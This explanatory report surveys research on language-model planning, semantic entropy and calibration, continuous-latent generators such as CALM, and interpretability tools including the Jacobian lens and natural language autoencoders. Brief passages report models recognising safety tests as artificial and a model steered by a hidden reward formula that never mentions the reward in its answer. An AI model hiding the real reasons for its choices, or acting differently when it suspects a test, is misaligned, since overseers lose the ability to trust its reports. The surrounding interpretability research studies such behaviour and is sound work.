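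In most of the 23 models, the intervention is also weak evidence of planning, because it worked only at the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the activation there is much like replacing the word itself, so it would change the rhyme even in a model that improvises and uses that word only when it reaches the end of the next line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared that word with the newline after it. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word that the model would eventually write. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the newline did much better than one at the first word of the second line. They then copied activations from a run with a different rhyme, a method called activation patching. For instance, they took the activations from a first line ending in "fear" and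 put them into a run where the line ended in "fright". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations of every layer at one position:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models contain information about the rhyme at the newline, but only Gemma-3-27B relies on it there. In that model, five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other two models is too large to be explained by the small sample. Maar and colleagues also found a clear effect at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B and the older Gemma-2-9B.

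A probe that predicts a future word does not prove that the model has planned it. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model needs no plan. More generally, under greedy selection the prompt determines the whole continuation, so activations that record the prompt also carry information about what will follow. Activations at the newline may simply hold information about the line that has just ended.

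### How a model's first words change the rest

A plan can also change as the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this with Bayes' rule:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Here s is a possible complete response and I is the text so far. They argue that a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would write itself, and so leaves many responses open. At first, the model's general habits, P(s), strongly influence the response. As the model writes more, its own words narrow the possibilities, and the likely response can shift away from the one its first words suggested.

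Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write lists of 60 guesses at people's heights, and used the models' activations to predict the number that would appear eight tokens later. Predictions improved as the lists grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this as the model settling into a plan. But the experiment measured only how well activations predicted later numbers, and it used greedy selection, which often makes long lists repetitive and therefore easy to predict.

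A second experiment varied the text that the models started from. Each model continued a list of 64 numbers that were either drawn from a bell curve or written by the model itself. When the true mean was 50, Llama's first new number averaged 43.7 after the drawn numbers and 49.2 after its own. When the true mean was 0, the averages were −9.6 and −2.7. But when the true mean was −30, Llama did slightly worse after its own numbers, and none of the differences for Qwen was statistically significant. The evidence that a model's own output corrects its early mistakes is therefore limited to some cases in one model.

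### Measuring uncertainty over meanings

Whether or not a model plans, sampling tokens gives each possible meaning a probability. For a question x, the probability of a meaning c is the total probability of all the answers s that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every answer s that means c

The probabilities of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all count towards the same meaning. The resulting probabilities show how much the model's answers vary in substance but, as in the earlier example of the report and the work of fiction, not whether it settled on a meaning before choosing its words.

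Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this variation in three steps. They sample several answers to a question and group the ones that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, and another language model makes that judgement. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

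SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six answers mean "Paris" while four mean "Lyon". Taking the share of answers in each group as its probability gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673

or about 0.67 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers meant "Paris", the semantic entropy would be 0. If they had ten different meanings, it would be 2.30. Counting strings instead of meanings would give 2.30 whenever all ten answers had different wordings, even if they all meant "Paris". (The main version of the method weights the answers by the probabilities that the model assigns them, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.)

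The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant in some samples and a similar but wrong one in others. They tested six models on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's final hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct. The models were from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

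The score also depends on how finely the method separates meanings. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

### Calibration at the level of meaning

Entropy measures how much answers vary, but not how much confidence a given level of agreement justifies. A model is calibrated if its answers are right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other levels. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated about the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

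Across more than 650 experiments, base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters. Models with further training as assistants were often overconfident. Base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on school maths problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

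The proposed explanation connects calibration to what a model represents before it writes. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on certain questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict text better by lowering the probability of its most likely answers to those questions, and training should find such an easy improvement. But the model has to start this adjustment at the first token, so it already needs some representation of how likely it is to end up giving each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training finds these improvements, and have only partial theoretical support for that assumption.

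They checked the explanation by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 models and training them to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Where these predictions were good, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. This shows that the distribution is easy to learn from the model, but not that the original model computes it. If it does, it may represent before answering that "Paris" has a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 40%, without having chosen between them.

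This kind of confidence can be overestimated if the same samples are used to choose an answer and to measure confidence in it. If a model is evenly split between two answers, chance alone will usually put one ahead in ten samples, and the leading answer will have an average share of about 62%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this bias by using a separate set of samples for each step. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to improve calibration through training. Its method rewards correct answers and also rewards samples for agreeing more when they are right than when they are wrong.

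### Consistent mistakes

None of these measures can identify a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If ten samples all name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all named Canberra. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and applies the term only when the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all share the same wrong meaning. Farquhar acknowledged the limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, adding that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

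More samples would not help because, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, semantic entropy depends only on the model's own output distribution. Two questions with the same pattern of agreement get the same score, even if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. Good calibration would not help either, because it is an average over many questions. A model can be right 99% of the time when its samples all agree and still repeat a common misconception in the remaining 1%. Catching that error would take information from a different source, such as a reliable outside reference or the model's activations, if the information is encoded there.

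## Models built to sample from a continuous space of meanings

In an ordinary language model, the only random step is picking each token. Some experimental systems instead draw a vector at random first, and another network then turns it into text. The claim that a model samples a point and then puts it into words is literally true of these systems. Whether the point counts as a meaning depends on what the vector contains, which varies a lot between systems.

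### An autoencoder for sentences

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman et al., 2015) describes an early system of this kind, an autoencoder whose encoder turns a sentence into a code vector and whose decoder reconstructs the sentence from that vector. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the model draws the number from a bell curve with that mean and spread. To write a new sentence, the model skips the encoder, draws a code from a standard bell curve called the prior, and runs the decoder on it.

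Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

loss = −log p(sentence | z) + β × KL

Here z is the code, and the first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the sentence. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the prior, and β sets its weight. Without the KL term, the codes of real sentences could be scattered where the prior has low probability, and most random draws from the prior would decode to nonsense.

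For one number in the code, the second term (the KL term) equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every sentence, the number carries no information. Bowman's decoder also received the earlier words of the sentence and could guess the next word fairly well from those alone, so training tended to push the KL term to zero. This left an ordinary word-by-word model that still drew a random code before writing, although the code had no effect on the text. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Bowman and colleagues countered it by gradually increasing the weight of the KL term and by hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder.

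### Predicting the next sentence as a vector

In *Large Concept Models* (2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to longer texts, treating each sentence as one "concept". An existing encoder, SONAR, turns each sentence so far into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and SONAR's decoder turns that vector into text. SONAR covers up to 200 languages, so in principle the decoder can express the same vector in any of them. According to *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025), SONAR's developers started from a translation model and trained it both to translate sentences and to restore corrupted ones.

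Only some versions of the Large Concept Model use sampling. One version is trained to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the vector of the real next sentence. If two next sentences are equally likely, the best prediction is the midpoint between their vectors, which may decode to neither sentence. This version also always gives the same vector for the same text. Other versions use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps, so different runs can produce different sentences.

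*SONAR-LLM* (2025) drops the random draw again. It predicts a single vector for the next sentence, passes it through SONAR's fixed decoder and learns from the errors in the resulting tokens. The paper reports competitive text quality for versions with 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that reason without writing words, by feeding a hidden state back as the next input. These systems don't make a random draw either.

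### Drawing four tokens at once

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller units than sentences. Its system, CALM, groups text into chunks of a fixed number of tokens, usually four, and represents each chunk as one vector. This is meant to speed up generation, since a model that writes four tokens per step needs a quarter as many steps.

The autoencoder needs only ten numbers to store four tokens and restore more than 99.9% of them, but Shao and colleagues found it practically impossible to train a good language model on such codes. A small error in a tightly packed code can make the decoder produce unrelated tokens, and a model that generates codes always makes small errors. They therefore used a variational autoencoder with a 128-number code, and randomly removed 15% of the input tokens and 15% of the code during training. The decoder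 still restores more than 99.9% of tokens when random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 shifts every number in the code.

Posterior collapse appeared here too. With the plain KL term, 71 of the 128 numbers stopped carrying information, and the language model trained on these codes did worse than one trained on codes learned without the term. Shao and colleagues fixed this by setting a floor for each number's KL penalty, so that reducing it further does not lower the training loss.

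CALM then generates text in a loop:

1. A small network combines the embeddings of the last four tokens into one input vector.
2. A transformer processes this input together with the earlier ones and computes a hidden state.
3. A "generative head" takes the hidden state and a vector of random noise and computes a 128-number code.
4. The decoder turns the code into logits for four positions and picks the top token at each.
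5. The four tokens join the text, and the loop starts again.

The noise at step 3 is the only source of randomness, because the code determines the four tokens. A 100-token answer therefore takes 25 random draws, one for every four tokens. Shao and colleagues tried feeding the code back into the transformer in place of the tokens, but the model performed noticeably worse.

CALM can't learn by giving the real next code a high probability, as standard models do with tokens, because a softmax needs a finite list of options and there are infinitely many codes. It uses an energy loss instead, which requires only samples:

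loss = 2 × E‖z̃ − z‖ − E‖z̃ − z̃′‖

Here z is the code of the real next chunk, z̃ and z̃′ are two independent samples from the model, and E stands for the average. The first term makes the loss lower when samples are close to the real code, and the second makes it lower when samples differ from each other. Suppose a code were a single number, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an average loss of 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, while a model that draws 0 or 1 with equal probability has an average loss of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The energy loss is therefore lower for the model that matches the real distribution, whereas squared error would be lower for the constant 0.5. In training, Shao and colleagues estimate the averages from eight samples from the model and 100 samples of the real chunk's code.

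Temperature also needs a new method that adjusts the odds of whole chunks, not of single tokens as in an ordinary model. For a temperature of 0.5, the software draws two chunks, keeps the result if they are identical and otherwise starts again. A chunk with probability 0.5 is drawn twice with probability 0.25, and a chunk with probability 0.1 is drawn twice with probability 0.01, so the odds between them rise from 5:1 to 25:1.

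Shao and colleagues devised a score called BrierLM to compare CALM with standard transformers. For each test, the model generates two continuations of a text. Each one that matches the real text adds a point, and a point is subtracted if the two match each other. The final score combines the results for sequences of one to four tokens, with a maximum of 100. Among standard models, BrierLM rises as the usual measure of prediction error falls, with a correlation of −0.966.

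| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per token written (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Transformer-M | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| CALM-L | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

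CALM-M scores slightly below the smallest transformer but needs 44% less compute to train and 34% less to generate text. The training saving shrinks as the models get larger. Judging by the two larger transformers in the table, CALM-XL scores about as well as a standard transformer would with the same training compute, though it still needs less compute to generate text. CALM saves compute by taking fewer steps. With one token per vector, it needed more compute than a standard transformer and performed worse.

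CALM fits the literal claim well, but its codes are hardly meanings, because the encoder's only input is a chunk of four tokens. For example, with a typical vocabulary, "The capital of France is Paris, and" and "The capital of Spain is Paris, and" have the same second chunk, "is Paris, and". The encoder treats that chunk identically in both, although the first statement is true and the second is false. Only the transformer's hidden state, which depends on all the earlier tokens, could distinguish them.

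### Starting from noise

In *AURORA-LM*, Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) use diffusion to generate longer stretches of text. They first train an autoencoder that turns a text into a sequence of vectors. Each vector can depend on all the text up to its position, including whether "France" or "Spain" came earlier. They then freeze the autoencoder and train a second network to generate such sequences.

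Training mixes a clean vector x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean vector, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict x₀ from the mixture. To generate text, it starts with pure noise and moves towards t = 0 in small steps, using its current prediction of x₀ to choose the direction. It finishes one block of vectors before starting the next. The decoder turns the finished vectors into tokens.

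Earlier systems often compressed their codes to make them easier to generate. Liang and colleagues argue that this discards details the decoder needs, such as exact words and their order. Their model, AURORA-LM, keeps the full code and simplifies generation in other ways. For example, the network receives a compressed version of the noisy vector but still predicts the complete clean one. In their tests, AURORA-LM did better than the other continuous and diffusion-based models at free writing and at summarising news articles. A version with a billion parameters also outperformed a larger public latent-diffusion model.

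### Steering a standard model with a random vector

A standard model can also receive a random vector as part of its input. In *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026) observed that placing a pancake recipe before a request for a love poem produces a love poem with pancakes in it. They wanted to get such variety without writing the extra text themselves. Their method uses a separate encoder to turn the prompt into a vector, then adds random noise. A small network called a projector converts the result into an input the model can process like a token. The model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, stays unchanged. It writes an answer from the prompt and the random vector, and a second call rewrites the answer to fit the instructions.

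On NoveltyBench, which counts how many substantially different answers a model gives to one prompt, 30 ordinary samples contained 6.8 different answers on average. The new method produced 16.5. G2, an existing method for increasing variety, produced 13.6 but scored higher on usefulness. Using G2 for the first answers and random vectors for the rest gave the best results on both measures.

The benefit of this method seems to come from giving the model some arbitrary context and to depend little on where in the space the vector lies. This counts against Bystroński and colleagues' description of the method as exploring a structured space of meanings. The encoder's vectors have a natural spread of about 4.8. When Bystroński and colleagues varied the amount of noise from 0.5 to 10,000, the number of different answers in 15 samples stayed between 10.6 and 10.8, even though the prompt's own vector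 contributes practically nothing at the highest setting. They acknowledge that they don't know why the method tolerates so much noise. The projector does matter, since inserting random vectors without it gave only six or seven different answers.

They also explain why they did not use a variational autoencoder. Its prior is a single connected cloud, but the vectors a language model works with form separate clusters, and real text rarely falls in the gaps between them. A continuous function maps a connected set to another connected set, so if it maps some codes from the cloud to one cluster and some to another, it must map others to the gap between them. The model has had little training there and may behave unpredictably.

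The proof shows that some codes fall into the gap, but it does not show that many do. Suppose codes are numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the clusters lie near −1 and 1, and the function is tanh(100z), which rises very steeply around zero. The function maps only about 1.2% of codes to values between −0.9 and 0.9. The argument also applies to Bystroński and colleagues' own method, which draws from a connected cloud and sends the result through a continuous projector. They did not test an autoencoder for comparison, so although the geometric mismatch is real, its practical effect is unknown.

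### What the codes have to contain

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" need different codes, because the decoder has to produce a different city for each. But the training objective penalizes a wrong word equally in both sentences and doesn't mark either as true. Training on translation doesn't change this, since a good translation of a false sentence is also false. These codes should therefore preserve what a sentence asserts but not whether it is true.

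This is an inference from the training objective, and training can produce structure that the objective doesn't require. An autoencoder whose codes are too small would restore common sentences better than rare ones. If people write true sentences more often than false ones, its codes could then correlate with truth. CALM restores nearly every token, which leaves little room for this effect. An encoder that starts from a trained translation model could also keep some of that model's knowledge.

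The inference doesn't cover the network that generates the codes. That network is trained to predict what comes next, so if truth helps to predict text, training should favor representing truth there just as it would in an ordinary language model. An experiment on these systems would need to test the codes and the generator's hidden states separately.

### Evidence from sentence embeddings

The nearest evidence concerns sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts, mostly for search. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) tested whether the propositions in a sentence can be identified from its embedding. A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another was correct for 92.8% of sentence-proposition pairs when it read the texts themselves. Comparing embeddings did not work, because the cosine similarity between a sentence and a proposition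 was about 0.7 whether or not the sentence contained the proposition. However, a linear probe could partly recover how many propositions a sentence contains. Given two sentences of equal length, it picked the one with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time.

Li and colleagues conclude that which propositions a sentence contains cannot be linearly recovered from current embeddings. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tried only fixed geometric comparisons on a pilot set of 48 sentences and did not train a classifier on pairs of embeddings. The experiment also doesn't test whether embeddings encode truth, since a sentence can contain a false proposition.

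A trained classifier recovers much more. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained one on pairs of sentence embeddings to tell whether the second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it, and it was right 87% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from typical wording in the second sentences, because the classifier also received their embeddings separately. Cosine similarity failed badly on the same embedding model. Adeola compared each original text with a copy that changed a fact, such as replacing "magnesium" with "beryllium", and with a wordy but faithful rewrite. The copy with the changed fact was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was in 99.58% of 8,327 comparisons.

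The test is harsh because the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals. Even so, the average similarity between original and altered copy was 0.992, which shows that changing one fact moves the vector very little. After training on more than 66,000 examples, the model ranked the faithful rewrite first 29% of the time. Such training partly determines which details an embedding emphasises. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) trained a later version of SONAR to notice changed numbers, and that version then made mistakes when a correct translation had converted the units.

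These experiments compare texts with each other, so a text and its rewrite could both be false. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, comes closer to testing truth. Marín studied encoders whose training places related texts near each other, and predicted that "Sydney" and "Canberra" would be inseparable as answers to a question about Australia's capital, because both fit the question equally well. The test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that pairs a true answer with a common misconception:

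| Method | AUROC for true against false answers |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the question | 0.365 |
| Direction from question to answer, compared with the average for true answers | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The false answers tended to lie closer to the questions than the true ones did, and the directional score was no better than chance. The trained classifier did better, which Marín attributes to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious. That is plausible, but Marín reports no test with answers matched for length and tone, so the classifier's score of 0.731 could partly reflect information about truth. The result might also differ for other kinds of errors, since TruthfulQA focuses on mistakes that many people make.

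In another experiment, Marín had a person without expert knowledge invent answers to 212 questions. Depending on the encoder, the correct answer was closer to the question than the invented one in 69% to 78% of cases. Vocabulary borrowed from another topic moved answers away from the question, as when one invented answer described the gene-editing tool CRISPR in terms of protein folding. Mistakes that kept the expected vocabulary, as in many of the programming answers, were much harder to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a similar contrast. A detector based on embeddings perfectly identified wrong answers taken from unrelated questions, but when the wrong answers were plausible errors written by ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged every faithful answer. Embeddings can therefore help detect answers that don't fit the question, but this doesn't mean they record whether an answer is false.

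Most of these encoders never had to reconstruct a text, so findings about them apply only loosely to a generator's codes. The known findings about SONAR's codes concern simpler properties, such as text length, which *SPARTA* (2025) found to be tracked by a single number in the code, with a correlation of −0.956. No published study appears to have probed Large Concept Models, CALM or AURORA-LM for whether a statement is true. The true and false statements about cities that Poulis and colleagues used would suit such a test. If a linear probe separated them in the generator's hidden states but not in SONAR's codes, that would support the idea that any representation of truth comes from predicting text rather than storing it.

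## Reading internal vectors back as text

The systems in the last section have a trained decoder that turns their vectors into text. An ordinary language model has a built-in readout only for its last layer, so researchers must build their own to put its intermediate vectors into words. Some tools rank single words by how strongly a vector promotes them. Others use a second language model trained to describe the vector.

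Most of the evidence about tools that read vectors as text concerns only whether a reading is faithful to the vector. Whether the reading is true, and whether the model registers that a false prompt is false, are separate questions. For example, if a tool reads the vector at the end of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as that same sentence, the reading may be faithful even though the sentence is false. If the tool instead produced "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the reading would be true but might come from the tool's own knowledge. Neither reading would show whether the model registers that the prompt is wrong.

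### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. Write U(h) for the logits that the matrix gives for a vector h. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final activation is the intermediate one, hₗ, plus everything that later layers add, rₗ. Leaving out normalisation,

U(h_final) = U(hₗ) + U(rₗ)

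The logit lens keeps the first term and drops the second, which is what the remaining layers add. The dropped term is large in earlier layers but small near the end of the model, where the reading therefore comes close to the model's actual prediction.

The model may also store a concept along a different direction from the one its output layer uses for the word. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the unembedding columns were (0, 1) for "France" and (1, 0) for "Spain". If a middle layer stores France as (1, 0) and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens decodes the middle vector as "Spain".

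The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a separate linear map for each layer, so it could learn the swap. Training adjusts each map so that its reading matches the model's final output, which is a poor target for studying the intermediate steps. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower is" by computing "France" first and then "Paris". At the layer that holds "France", a map scores better if it shows "Paris". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on such prompts, which made it less useful than the plain logit lens for following a computation.

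### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published that paper in July 2026 to introduce a different correction, the Jacobian lens. It measures what a small change to an activation does to the activations that follow. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of the final activation for each unit of a very small change in number j of the intermediate one. Anthropic's researchers computed Jacobians on 1,000 prompts resembling training text and averaged them:

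Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

The average E covers all prompts, all positions t, and for each t every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on words that the model might write much later. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(U(norm(Jₗ hₗ)))

In the two-number example, Jₗ would be the matrix that swaps the numbers, and the lens would correctly read (1, 0) as "France". If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, the formula would give the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones.

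Averaging over many prompts separates a representation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effects in a particular prompt. A representation of France might make "Paris" more likely in a geography quiz and "euro" more likely in a question about currencies, but in the average these effects count for less than its tendency to make the model mention France.

The readings can contain steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They read the activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". Earlier layers gave "arithmetic", later ones "nine" and then "seven", and the final layers "edly", the rest of the word. In tests over many trials, the target concepts almost never appeared without the instruction, so it is unlikely that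 the researchers found these words just by searching many layers until a suitable one turned up.

In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's readings are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the lens's errors to including very noisy Jacobians from certain positions in the average. Their J++ lens clusters the activations at each layer, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

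### Most of the activation lies outside the words

The Jacobian lens gives one direction for every vocabulary entry. There are more entries than dimensions, so an unrestricted combination of these directions could reproduce an activation in many ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore allows only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. The paper calls the set of all such combinations the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

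This small part matters a great deal for what the model can report. The researchers built a vector for each of many concepts from the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average for 100 others. They split each vector into its J-space part, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Then they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item by changing the activations, using changes of equal size for each part:

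| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five words |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two items | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% disappeared when the researchers kept the lens directions at their original values, so the rest of the vector had produced that 5% through the J-space.

Some of this contrast arises because the method picks directions by their effect on output words. It is harder to explain another experiment this way. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" only when it came to report what it had detected, so the direction made the concept available without simply forcing the model to write the word.

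However, a word's absence from the readings is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In one comparison, the model read the same passage after two different questions. When asked which word would come next, it continued the passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readings. The word did appear after the question about when the events took place. The model used the tense both times, but the label entered the J-space only when the task called for it. Similarly, a model could encode that a statement is false without the word "false" appearing in any reading, and a linear probe might still find that information in the 90% of the variance outside the J-space.

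A word that does appear also needs interpretation, because a list of words is not a statement. When researchers told models to ignore a concept, it still appeared in the readings more often than when they gave no instruction about it. In safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared when a model seemed to recognise that the scenario was artificial. If "fake" appeared in the reading at the end of "Sydney is the capital of Australia", it could refer to the sentence, the situation or something else. To find out, researchers would have to compare many true and false sentences of the same form, as they do with probes.

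### Training a model to write the description

A description in sentences can say how concepts relate, which a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper Anthropic published in May, obtain such descriptions from two models that they train together. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation. It then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model's lower layers, receives only the description and turns it back into a vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

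loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate word choices, which training can't adjust by small amounts. Its reward is higher when R(z) is closer to h.

This loss does not require the text to be accurate, or even readable. A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy also writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 the opening of a text and ask for the features that a language model would be "thinking about" to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. In some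 early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be from guessing the average, a remainder three times as large as the most that the J-space ever accounted for. If the truth of a statement takes up only a sliver of the variance, a description can leave it out at almost no cost to the score.

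The descriptions seem to carry their information in the ordinary meaning of their words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. If the two networks had been using a private code, these changes should have made the reconstructions much worse.

The warm start is a weakness because it teaches the verbaliser what a description of a model's thinking should sound like before it has any evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces biases they have not studied carefully. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs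 of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent signs of social emotion because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. A plausible description is therefore not enough, and changing the description and observing what the model does gives better evidence.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, in which an earlier Claude model had represented "rabbit" before starting its second line. They applied their method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline after "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They then edited it, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one vector from the other gave a direction:

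Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

When they added enough of this direction to the activation at the newline, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the plan. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

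One weakness of this experiment is that the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the direction may simply make "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the formula and added the resulting direction at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, so the description had probably captured something that the model used to choose its answer. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the effect doesn't seem to reproduce in the public version of the model.

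Descriptions have also suggested causes that researchers could check against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint cues. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

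### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

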